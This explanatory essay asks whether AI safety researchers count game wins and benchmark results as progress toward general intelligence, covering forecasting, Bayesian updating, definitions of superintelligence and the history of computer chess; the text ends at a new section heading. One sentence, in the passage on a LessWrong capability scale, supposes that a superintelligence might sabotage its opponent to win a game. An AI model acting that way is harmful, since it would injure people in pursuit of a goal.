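# Does the AI safety community count game wins and other milestones as progress toward general intelligence?

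## What would it mean for a game win to count as progress?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a milestone is a publicly recognisable feat by an AI system, such as beating a human champion or passing a set score on a test. Many of the best-known milestones come from games. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and later programs beat or matched strong human players at Go, StarCraft and Diplomacy. Games suit researchers because the rules are fixed, the score is exact and good human players are available for comparison. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have argued for years over what a win shows about intelligence in general, which is much harder to judge than the win itself.

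Deep Blue was a narrow AI, meaning a system that performs well in one domain and cannot act in others. It could not play poker, for example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Definitions differ in detail, and some people think AGI has already arrived. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that counted current systems as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher but agrees that the point is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is a useful landmark for hikers below but a poor one once they are surrounded by mist and arguing about whether they are inside the cloud.

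### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, forecasters, funders and writers who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Many of them argue in public on the websites LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) concluded that the AI safety community is an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of several overlapping circles that had formed since the early 2000s around effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly in moral decisions) and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). They studied four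 of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Because forecasting is one of these shared activities, members have a standing reason to ask what each new AI feat implies.

AI safety began in philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AGI as an existential risk before any system resembled one. The AI ethics community, a separate group of researchers and activists, focuses on the documented harms of systems already in use. When AGI will arrive matters less to them.

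The AI safety community is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers, up from roughly 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Readers objected that the estimate covers only people at organisations with a safety label, so it misses many academics and several Chinese groups, though one reader thought it overcounted some broad research institutes. The true figure is probably higher, but even if it were twice as high, the leading forecasters could all read one another's work.

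*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues' worry that such a tight network, relying heavily on trust and reputation, may become a monoculture in which people adopt the same conclusions from the same few sources. Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive, at least, do not look like a monoculture. In March 2026, Ord compared the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose middle estimate for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose middle estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045. The two were forecasting somewhat different things, but the 15-year gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

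### Timelines, takeoff and what depends on them

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI, or some other defined level of AI, will arrive. Takeoff is the course and speed of AI progress from roughly human level to far beyond it. LessWrong's *AI Timelines* distinguishes the two because someone can expect AGI soon and slow progress after it, or expect AGI late and fast progress after it. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades, and a "hard" takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months.

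Timelines directly affect decisions about careers and money. According to EA Forum's *Consequences of AI timelines*, they affect how much to discount work whose effects come late. Ord uses the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an influence. He gave a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI, by which he means AI capable of civilisation-wide change, would arrive within those five years. A book that came out after that would be largely wasted, so the project kept about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, and Ord concluded that such work was still worthwhile. If a milestone had persuaded him to raise the chance to 1 in 2, the book would have kept only half its value, and a quicker project might have been the better choice. The same calculation applies to a doctorate, a new research field or a slow climb through a government department.

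People's expectations about the speed of takeoff affect the kind of work they choose. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of debates between Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, explains that if takeoff is fast, the risks will look no more obvious later than they do now, so people should start on the hard technical problems. If it is slow, the world will have changed a lot by the time the danger is acute, and strengthening governments and other institutions makes more sense. A game result that convinced a researcher that AI abilities can jump suddenly might therefore push them toward technical work, even if it didn't change when they expected AGI.

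Some people in the community think timelines get too much attention. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite halt to developing the most advanced models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most changes in forecasts "simply are not decision-relevant if you have a strong intervention", and that people discuss timelines constantly partly because it "feels like a game". The objection works well for a campaigner who would want the same pause whether AGI were three years away or thirty, but less well for Ord's book, which uses the probability directly in its calculation. The PauseAI US leader also accepts that a careful estimate can be worth making.

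Ord cites a chart of the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, in which the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year window. The average doesn't show which events caused the drop. Ord's own forecast also remained very uncertain, with a middle estimate of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval that ran from 3 years to 100. Someone that uncertain could learn from a milestone, if milestones carry information.

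### The feats in question

These are the results that safety researchers have argued about most, or that best show how their arguments have changed:

- 1997: Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion.
- 2013 to 2015: a program from the London company DeepMind learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score.
- 2016: AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players.
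- 2017: AlphaGo Zero learned Go by self-play, that is, by playing against copies of itself, without studying human games.
- 2019: AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, in the video game StarCraft II.
- 2022: Cicero, from Meta, ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation.
- 2025: general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.
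- 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and 99.9% with a test setup that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Unlike most of the others, the last two involve general-purpose models. Developers train these models on broad data for many uses, whereas engineers built AlphaGo to play Go.

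### Three claims that a win might support

People who call a game win "progress toward AGI" may mean that AGI is near, that the method behind the win is general, or that AI abilities can rise suddenly, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The early reactions to AlphaGo show how easily the claims can be confused. After DeepMind announced in January 2016 that the program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected comments from AI researchers. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, said that many experts had not expected a computer to crack Go in the next decade. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that the techniques seemed "general enough to be applicable also to other scenarios". Krakovna was commenting on timing and Rossi on method, and neither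 was forecasting AGI. Bart Selman ranked the result above Deep Blue as a new technique in machine learning but below it in performance, since AlphaGo had not yet faced the best human player.

A game win could show generality in the trained program or in the method that trained it. AlphaGo could only play Go, so the program was as narrow as Deep Blue. The method that produced it might still work on other problems, which can be tested by trying it on them and measuring how much human engineering each one needs. Even a method that works on every board game may depend on conditions that board games happen to supply, such as exact scoring and practice games that can easily be run in unlimited numbers. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) makes a similar criticism of the superhuman results in Go, attributing them to "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts". It defines AGI as the ability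 to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, a program that becomes champion after millions of practice games has shown great skill at Go, but its win gives little evidence about how well it learns.

Showing that progress jumped suddenly takes a record of how strong the best programs were a year earlier, how quickly they had been improving, and whether somebody simply spent far more on computers. A single win is only one data point, and expert surprise is a poor substitute for the record. When experts expect a win in ten years and it comes this year, ability may have jumped, or the experts may have misjudged steady progress. Even a real jump in one game is only an analogy for takeoff, which concerns systems at or beyond human level across many domains.

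The claim that AGI is near is the hardest for a win to support. Evidence that the method is general supports it somewhat, because a method that works on many problems leaves less for researchers to invent. But a general method might still need decades of hardware improvements, and AGI could come from a method that never won a championship. A researcher could reasonably conclude from a match that the method is general, remain unsure about jumps, and barely change their timeline.

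### How far should a win move a forecast?

To update is to change the probability one gives to a claim after seeing evidence. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, fixes the size of the change:

P(near | win) = P(win | near) × P(near) ÷ [P(win | near) × P(near) + P(win | not near) × P(not near)]

P(near) is the probability, before the match, that AGI is near. P(win | near) is the probability of the win if AGI is near, and P(win | not near) is the probability of the win if AGI is not near.

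Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and then a program wins at a difficult game. Suppose also that the win was twice as likely if AGI is near (60%) as if it is not (30%). Out of 100 possible worlds, AGI is near in 20, and the program wins in 12 of those. AGI is not near in the other 80, and the program wins in 24 of those. The program therefore wins in 36 worlds, and AGI is near in 12 of them, so the researcher's probability that AGI is near rises from 20% to 33%.

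Suppose the same researcher, considering the same match, instead gives the win a 0.50 chance if AGI is near and a 0.45 chance if it is not. The win then happens in 10 of the 20 worlds where AGI is near and in 36 of the 80 where it is not. AGI is near in 10 of those 46 worlds, or about 22%, so the win barely raises the forecast from 20%.

An impressive win can therefore be weak evidence. Under the formula, its strength depends only on how much likelier the win was if AGI is near than if AGI is far away, not on how hard the game is or how much the result astonished the audience. A win can be nearly as likely if AGI is far away when, for instance, a rich company has spent years on a program for that game alone.

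The rule also applies to losses. In the first version of the example, a researcher whose estimate would rise to 33% after a win must lower it to 12.5% after a loss. In the second, a loss lowers the estimate only to about 18.5%. Someone who counts every win as a sign of AGI but ignores every loss is not updating in this sense.

In real cases people have to estimate the two chances, and much of the disagreement is about the second, the chance that a system would do well without reasoning well about new problems. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to lower it by making their games unlike existing ones. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to check that no level after the introductory one could be won by luck. They believe that high scores on their two earlier tests came partly from heavy training on similar puzzles. During a check of Google's Gemini 3, the model used those puzzles'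 number code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. If training on near-copies could have produced a good score, that score is likely whether or not the system reasons well about new problems, so the two chances are closer together.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies' claims, called the model's success on the carefully designed test "great and impressive" but no proof of AGI. He expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and thought the key unknown was how robust its newly displayed abilities were.

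## How do definitions of superintelligence affect what a game win can show?

A program that plays Go better than any human but does nothing else is not a superintelligence under any of the main definitions, though the reasons differ. Some definitions require success in many domains, some are based on how efficiently a system learns, and others are based on its effect on the world. These criteria determine which further achievements would bring a program closer to superintelligence.

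### Definitions by breadth

The best-known definition of superintelligence, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom writes that Deep Fritz, a chess program that beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, does not qualify because it is smart only within chess. The Go program does not qualify either, because it is smart only within Go.

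Yorick Wilks (2019), an AI researcher and a critic of Bostrom, explained that a definition of this kind has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Without that condition, a pocket calculator would be a superintelligence. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, an introduction for newcomers, also singles out "virtually all domains" as the important part of the definition.

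Bostrom doesn't list the domains. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) starts from an explicit set of games, in the broad sense that game theorists use. To count as superhuman, an AGI must outperform the human player in at least one game in the set and do no worse than the human in any. Experts must also judge its strategy to be no worse than average in every game. The Go program meets the first condition but fails the second if the set includes a game it cannot play. It could pass if Go were the only game in the set, so how demanding a definition by breadth is depends on which domains it includes.

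A scale on LessWrong grades performance within one domain at a time:

- Subhuman: worse than most people.
- Par-human: about as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than everyone most of the time, and better than most people all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than everyone by a wide margin.
- Optimal: as good as it is possible to be.

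On this scale, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The scale includes "optimal" because even a superintelligence cannot beat a careful opponent at games such as noughts and crosses. The Go program may be strongly superhuman at Go, but it is subhuman at everything else. Someone who uses the scale can fully credit the program's win without calling it superintelligent.

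Even a grade within one domain can be disputed, because a program can beat everyone and still judge some positions worse than people do. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discusses chess programs so strong that one of them, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 after starting two pawns down. Yet the essay also gives a blocked position in which White's extra pieces cannot achieve anything. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, which relies heavily on searching ahead, rates White as clearly winning.

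The choice of human opponent matters too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, excludes AlphaGo from its definition of superintelligence because AlphaGo is superhuman in only one domain. The report also compares superintelligence with large organisations instead of individuals. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A program that beats every Go champion one at a time has not shown that it could beat such a group, even at Go.

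### Optimisation and services

In a 2008 essay on LessWrong, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. An agent optimises by steering events towards outcomes that rank high in its preferences. Yudkowsky measured optimisation by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If that fraction is 1 in 1,024, the agent has exerted ten bits of optimisation, because halving the possibilities ten times leaves 1 in 1,024. "Efficient" refers to the resources the agent uses, and "cross-domain" excludes the Go program, which steers with great precision but can only steer stones on a board.

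The page with the LessWrong scale illustrates the difference with noughts and crosses. In the abstract game, a superintelligence can only draw against a careful opponent. In a real match, it might sabotage the opponent if it had a strong enough goal of winning. The Go program can't do anything like that, because it can only make moves on the board.

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued instead in a January 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that very general capabilities could come from a large collection of specialised AI services, each with a limited task. Some would develop new services, so the collection could extend itself without any single agent that did everything. This resembles collective superintelligence, one of Bostrom's three forms, along with speed and quality. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a LessWrong reading group's notes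 on his book, a collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects and improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better.

In Drexler's picture, the Go program is still not a superintelligence, but it could be part of one. Its narrowness matters less than how much time and expert work the next specialised program takes. If each one takes a team of experts several years, a win at Go is weak evidence about when the collection will cover most tasks. The win is much stronger evidence if an automated process can produce a champion for any new task in a week, even though each champion is just as narrow.

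### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave breadth a mathematical form. Legg later co-founded DeepMind. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's score is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

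Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, here the Go program. Formally, it is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, such as Go against a particular opponent. It determines what the agent observes and what earns a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
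- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

The set E of environments is infinite, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but intelligence tests reward the simpler pattern.

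Under these weights, a single complicated game adds almost nothing to an agent's score. Suppose the shortest description of Go and an opponent takes 1,000 bits. That environment then has a weight of 2^(−1000), so perfect play, which earns the full reward of 1, adds only about 10^(−301) to the score. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. Raising the expected reward there by just 0.01 adds about 0.00001, roughly 10^296 times as much as perfect play at Go.

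Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low on their measure of intelligence because it would earn a high reward at chess but low rewards elsewhere. They compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after each observation. It chooses the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The program would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a vast number of environments. They also point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

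But the formula penalises complexity as well as narrowness. Running a hospital is also complicated, so a program that did only that, even perfectly, would gain almost nothing too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Go would count for more under a different weighting. If it were one of 1,000 equally weighted tasks that people care about, perfect play would earn 0.1% of the maximum score. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, mention the option of restricting the formula to tasks of human interest, though a strict limit would undo many of the theory's guarantees.

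Nobody can calculate an exact score for a real program, because no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. The formula is more useful for thinking of intelligence as a continuum. The Go win counts a little on that continuum, but so little that the formula hardly differs in practice from Bostrom's outright exclusion.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, distinguished skill from intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Developers can give a system skill at Go by building in knowledge of the game or by supplying enormous amounts of practice.

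*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) applies a similar test to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It classes AlphaZero as narrow because the program learned by playing more than 5 million games against itself, not by generalising. A person who played one game a day for 30 years would play about 11,000. DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, whereas an AGI, according to the paper, would be able to learn chess and apply that expertise to shogi.

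Inefficient learning is a fair reason to withhold the word "intelligent", but it is less reassuring about what such programs can do. Computers can play millions of games in days, and with that much practice an inefficient learner can still overtake every human. A competitor who loses to it gains nothing from having learned more efficiently. Chollet's test matters most for tasks where practice is slow, expensive or impossible to simulate. Whether a system counts as intelligent may also depend on whether we test the finished player or the method that trained it.

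### Levels and scores for AGI

Other definitions grade systems on the way to AGI. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, who were at Google DeepMind, separate depth, which is how well a system performs, from breadth, which is the range of tasks it can handle. Their table has a row for each level of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems. These are the top three rows:

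| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

ChatGPT appeared in the general column at "Emerging", two levels below "Expert". The Go program belongs in the bottom row of the narrow column. Better play can move a program from one row to the next, but not into the general column. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the same framework and rates AlphaGo as superhuman instead of virtuoso, but the higher rating doesn't make it any broader.

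The table has only two columns, so it doesn't show smaller gains in breadth. AlphaGo played one game and AlphaZero played three, yet both are listed as "narrow". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this all-or-nothing treatment in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column for broad models that have reached expert level in some fields, such as medicine.

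In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use a leading psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. Each area counts for 10% of a single score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

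The Go program would score close to zero because it could not read the questions. The cap on each area also limits how much a broader system can gain from one impressive feat. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, so a successor would not score higher for proving a famous theorem. GPT-5 had 0% for long-term memory storage, where a less striking improvement would raise the total.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on processing speed would get 9 points towards AGI even if it could not retain anything new between sessions. Reynolds doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. This is a good objection to any score that adds up separate abilities, because some of them may be useless without the others.

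### Definitions by effect

Ord was forecasting transformative AI, which is defined by its consequences. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* compares the impact of such AI on society to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Go program also does not meet this definition, but only because mastery of Go changes little outside Go. An equally narrow program could meet it if its domain were important enough, as biological engineering might be.

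Many safety researchers care about breadth because they associate it with danger, but a system can be dangerous without being broad. In the opening discussion of LessWrong's *Superintelligence Reading Group*, on Bostrom's book, one commenter warned that systems "quite deficient in some ways, relative to people, may still be extremely dangerous", and thought that asking whether a machine can do everything a person can is the wrong test. Another participant replied that broadly human abilities are sufficient for concern but not necessary.

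Cost also matters more under a definition based on effects. In its notes, the group points out that "human-level" can mean as good as a human at any price, or at the price of a human. A system that needs a warehouse of computers to do one clerk's job might be a scientific landmark but have little economic effect. For someone waiting for transformative AI, the most informative wins are cheap ones in domains with large consequences, such as automated AI research.

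### A win can be evidence without being an instance

A definition of superintelligence based on breadth of ability determines whether the Go program is an instance of superintelligence, but not whether its win is evidence that superintelligence is near. That depends on how much more likely the win was if superintelligence is near than if it is far away.

Some authors draw the distinction in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists Deep Blue's win and the later wins at Go and shogi as evidence that AI can exceed human performance. It argues separately for breadth, citing the trend towards general-purpose models such as GPT-4. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) calls AlphaZero's results "remarkable steps towards General AI" and adds that the program is still a long way from it.

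The definition affects what a win is evidence about. A win might make a researcher more confident that AI will soon match a well-educated adult, but barely more confident that it will soon outperform organisations of tens of thousands of experts. Two people can react differently to the same match because they are forecasting different things.

The January 2019 EA Forum exchange *Is Superintelligence Here Already?* mixes the question of what counts as superintelligence with the question of what a game win shows. The poster, a former investment banker who had been reading Drexler's report, argued that AlphaZero had quickly reached superintelligent levels in three games without human intervention, and that AI had therefore "already far surpassed our own level of intelligence". The poster feared that corporations would use such systems to pursue profit at everyone else's expense, and offered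 to give £250 to a charity chosen by the first person to find a flaw in the argument.

One reply was that AlphaZero was superior "only in some domains", and that computers had been better than humans at some, such as arithmetic, for decades. The poster responded that if a human took up chess, Go and shogi and within a couple of weeks became far better than anyone else, everyone would call that person superintelligent. To the poster, people seemed unwilling to face reality when they so easily dismissed the same achievement in a machine.

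A commenter called Kit then partly agreed, saying that excelling at three games is more general than excelling at one. Kit's impression was that the AI safety community "recognises the importance of milestones like this". But Kit said superintelligence usually means something far more general, and quoted an older definition of Bostrom's that mentions scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Kit lightheartedly concluded that the disagreement was "merely a matter of definitions".

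Kit was right about whether AlphaZero was an instance, but the poster's comparison with a human also raises a question about evidence. The same feat can be strong evidence of general ability in a person but weak evidence of it in a machine. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor *g*. A person who mastered three games in two weeks would almost certainly be quick at many other things. Programs need not follow this pattern, as Deep Blue showed. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to the research on human intelligence.

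Success in three similar games is also weaker evidence of generality than success in three unrelated domains. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AlphaZero's training method is general, and expects it to succeed in 90% of new domains if it is and 30% if it isn't. Success in three unrelated domains would raise the researcher's estimate from 20% to 43%, then 69%, then 87%. But chess, shogi and Go are all two-player board games with exact rules and no hidden information. Suppose that a method that can master one of them has a 90% chance of mastering each of the others, whether or not it is general. Then the first success still raises the estimate to 43%, but the next two don't change it.

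The poster's worry about corporations did not depend on the word "superintelligence". Bostrom's definition doesn't determine how much harm narrow systems might do in the hands of profit-seeking companies. The poster acknowledged this in a later reply, describing the worry as a different issue from the one the EA community highlighted.

### Do these definitions make every feat easy to dismiss?

The complaint about easy dismissal applies well beyond AlphaZero. If superintelligence requires success in virtually all domains, a sceptic can correctly answer each new feat with "only chess", "only Go" or "only mathematics". The sceptic doesn't have to concede anything until AI succeeds in the last few domains, when the warning would come too late to be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues make a related complaint about AGI, which they call "a constantly moving goalpost", because people change the criteria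 as specialised systems master tasks that once seemed to require human intelligence.

The sceptic's answers show only that no single feat amounts to superintelligence, which is no reason to leave a forecast unchanged. In the example of the three unrelated domains, the researcher's confidence that the method was general rose from 20% to 87%, though the system never came close to superintelligence. Somebody who answered "only three domains" would have been right that the system did not meet the definition, but would have badly misjudged the method.

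A fixed list of domains also makes it harder to change the standard after seeing a system's results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits the ten-area approach with setting out its structure in advance. Anyone who wants to pass a system that excels in only some of the areas has to revise the definition openly, and so does a sceptic who wants to add an eleventh area after a model masters all ten. The score can also rise before a system meets the full definition, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it shows partial progress that a yes-or-no definition would hide.

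The objection still applies to Bostrom's wording, which has no list and gives no partial credit. Even a good list can miss evidence, because the ten-area score would give a champion Go program almost no credit, however surprising or general its method. Someone who wants to avoid dismissing every result therefore needs to give a definition and also say beforehand which results they would find much more likely if AGI were near. After AlphaZero, for example, a sceptic could have named a win at a game with hidden information, or success at a task outside games, as the next result that would change their mind.

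## Why did the computer victory at chess count for so little?

Researchers had named chess as a milestone well before a computer mastered it. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He argued that because most people believe chess requires thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, many commentators narrowed their definition of thinking.

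### The fruit fly of AI

Early hopes for computer chess were high. In a 1973 paper, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and William Chase wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger (2011) quotes them in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess.

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, which became the field's favourite comparison. He had been asked to justify the expensive computer time his institute was using for chess. Geneticists chose Drosophila, the fruit fly, because it breeds easily in a laboratory, and what they learned from it about heredity also applied to other species. Chess looked just as convenient, and Shannon thought it neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. One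 defender of the research, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the fly experiments of the First World War had led to genetic engineering only decades later, and expected the benefits of chess research to take similarly long.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", liked the comparison but thought his colleagues had wasted the opportunity. In a draft paper, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. Weeks after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had bred flies for racing since 1910. In that case, he wrote, "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

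Funders were also reluctant to be associated with chess research. In the 1970s McCarthy told a manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue's basic method was the one in Shannon's article. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on, building a tree of possible games. The complete tree would be too large to search, because with about 38 legal moves at each turn and 84 turns in a typical game, it would contain about 10^133 lines of play. The program therefore stops at some depth and uses a formula, the evaluation function, to estimate who is ahead in each position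 it has reached. A simple version counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and adds points for well-placed pieces.

The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, a careless reply by Black would give White a 9-point lead, but Black's best reply would leave White 3 points behind. After B, Black's best reply leaves the game level. White should play B, because a competent opponent would not allow the 9-point lead. This procedure is called minimax, since one player maximises the score and the other minimises it. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning saves work without changing the answer. If the program has already found that B keeps the game level, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply that leaves White 3 points behind, without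 checking Black's other replies.

Deep Blue examined an average of 200 million positions a second. It ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 chips made specially for chess. The designers tried to put every evaluation rule from the chess books onto the chips, along with rules to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers. Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, attribute its success to the chips, the parallel hardware, the complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games, and a strong emphasis on search extensions, which follow selected lines of play deeper than the rest.

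Even Kasparov found it hard to tell from Deep Blue's moves what kind of mind, if any, was behind them. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a magazine history of AI, the computer made an illogical move in the first game that looked to him like human desperation, and he suspected that a person had intervened. He was more worried that the machine had been creative, and the move still unsettled him in the deciding game. Campbell revealed years later that the move was a glitch in which the program had failed to settle on a best move and had picked one at random.

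### Why the techniques stayed in chess

Little of this was useful outside chess. The evaluation function measured things like the value of a bishop, and the chips could generate only chess moves. The search was more general, since minimax works in principle for any two-player game with exact rules and no hidden information. But it was practical only because chess has few enough possible moves each turn.

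Searching ahead takes far longer in Go than in chess because Go has more possible moves. McCarthy put the number at about 40 in a chess position and up to 361 in Go. Without pruning, a machine that examines 200 million positions a second would need about 20 seconds to look six turns ahead in chess, and about four months to do the same from an empty Go board.

McCarthy identified three features of human chess play that programs would need for harder problems:

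- **Selecting moves.** People ignore most legal moves and think only about the promising ones. Early programs did this too, but sometimes discarded good moves. Around 1969 programmers found that they could get better results by examining everything.
- **Reusing conclusions.** A person who has seen that a move is bad in one position will assume that it is bad in a similar one, unless something relevant has changed. An early Soviet program could do this. Its successors rejected the same moves millions of times.
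- **Dividing the problem.** People analyse the two sides of the board somewhat separately and then consider how they interact. Chess programs treated the position as a whole. McCarthy predicted that on a board 8 squares by 32, humans would play almost as well as usual, but programs would be unable to search deeply.

Programmers had abandoned the first two because raw computing power won more games. Shannon had preferred programs that picked out promising lines, as grandmasters do, and expected exhaustive search to be "both slow and a weak player". But in the early 1970s a program based on minimax and alpha-beta pruning won the first computer chess championships, and researchers almost completely gave up on Shannon's approach. Ensmenger explains that from then on every faster computer was automatically a better chess player, and writes that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly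 no one much cared."

If faster hardware is enough to produce a computer chess champion, one will eventually appear whether or not anyone is close to AGI. In that case, by Bayes' rule, the win should barely change a forecast of AGI.

McCarthy proposed making chess scientific again by limiting the computing power in tournaments, perhaps to one second per move on a standard personal computer, so that programmers could win only with better ideas. Kasparov was more hopeful in an editorial in late 2018. By then a phone app could be stronger than Deep Blue, but he thought AlphaZero showed that chess was still useful for studying cognition.

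### Board games were easier than seeing

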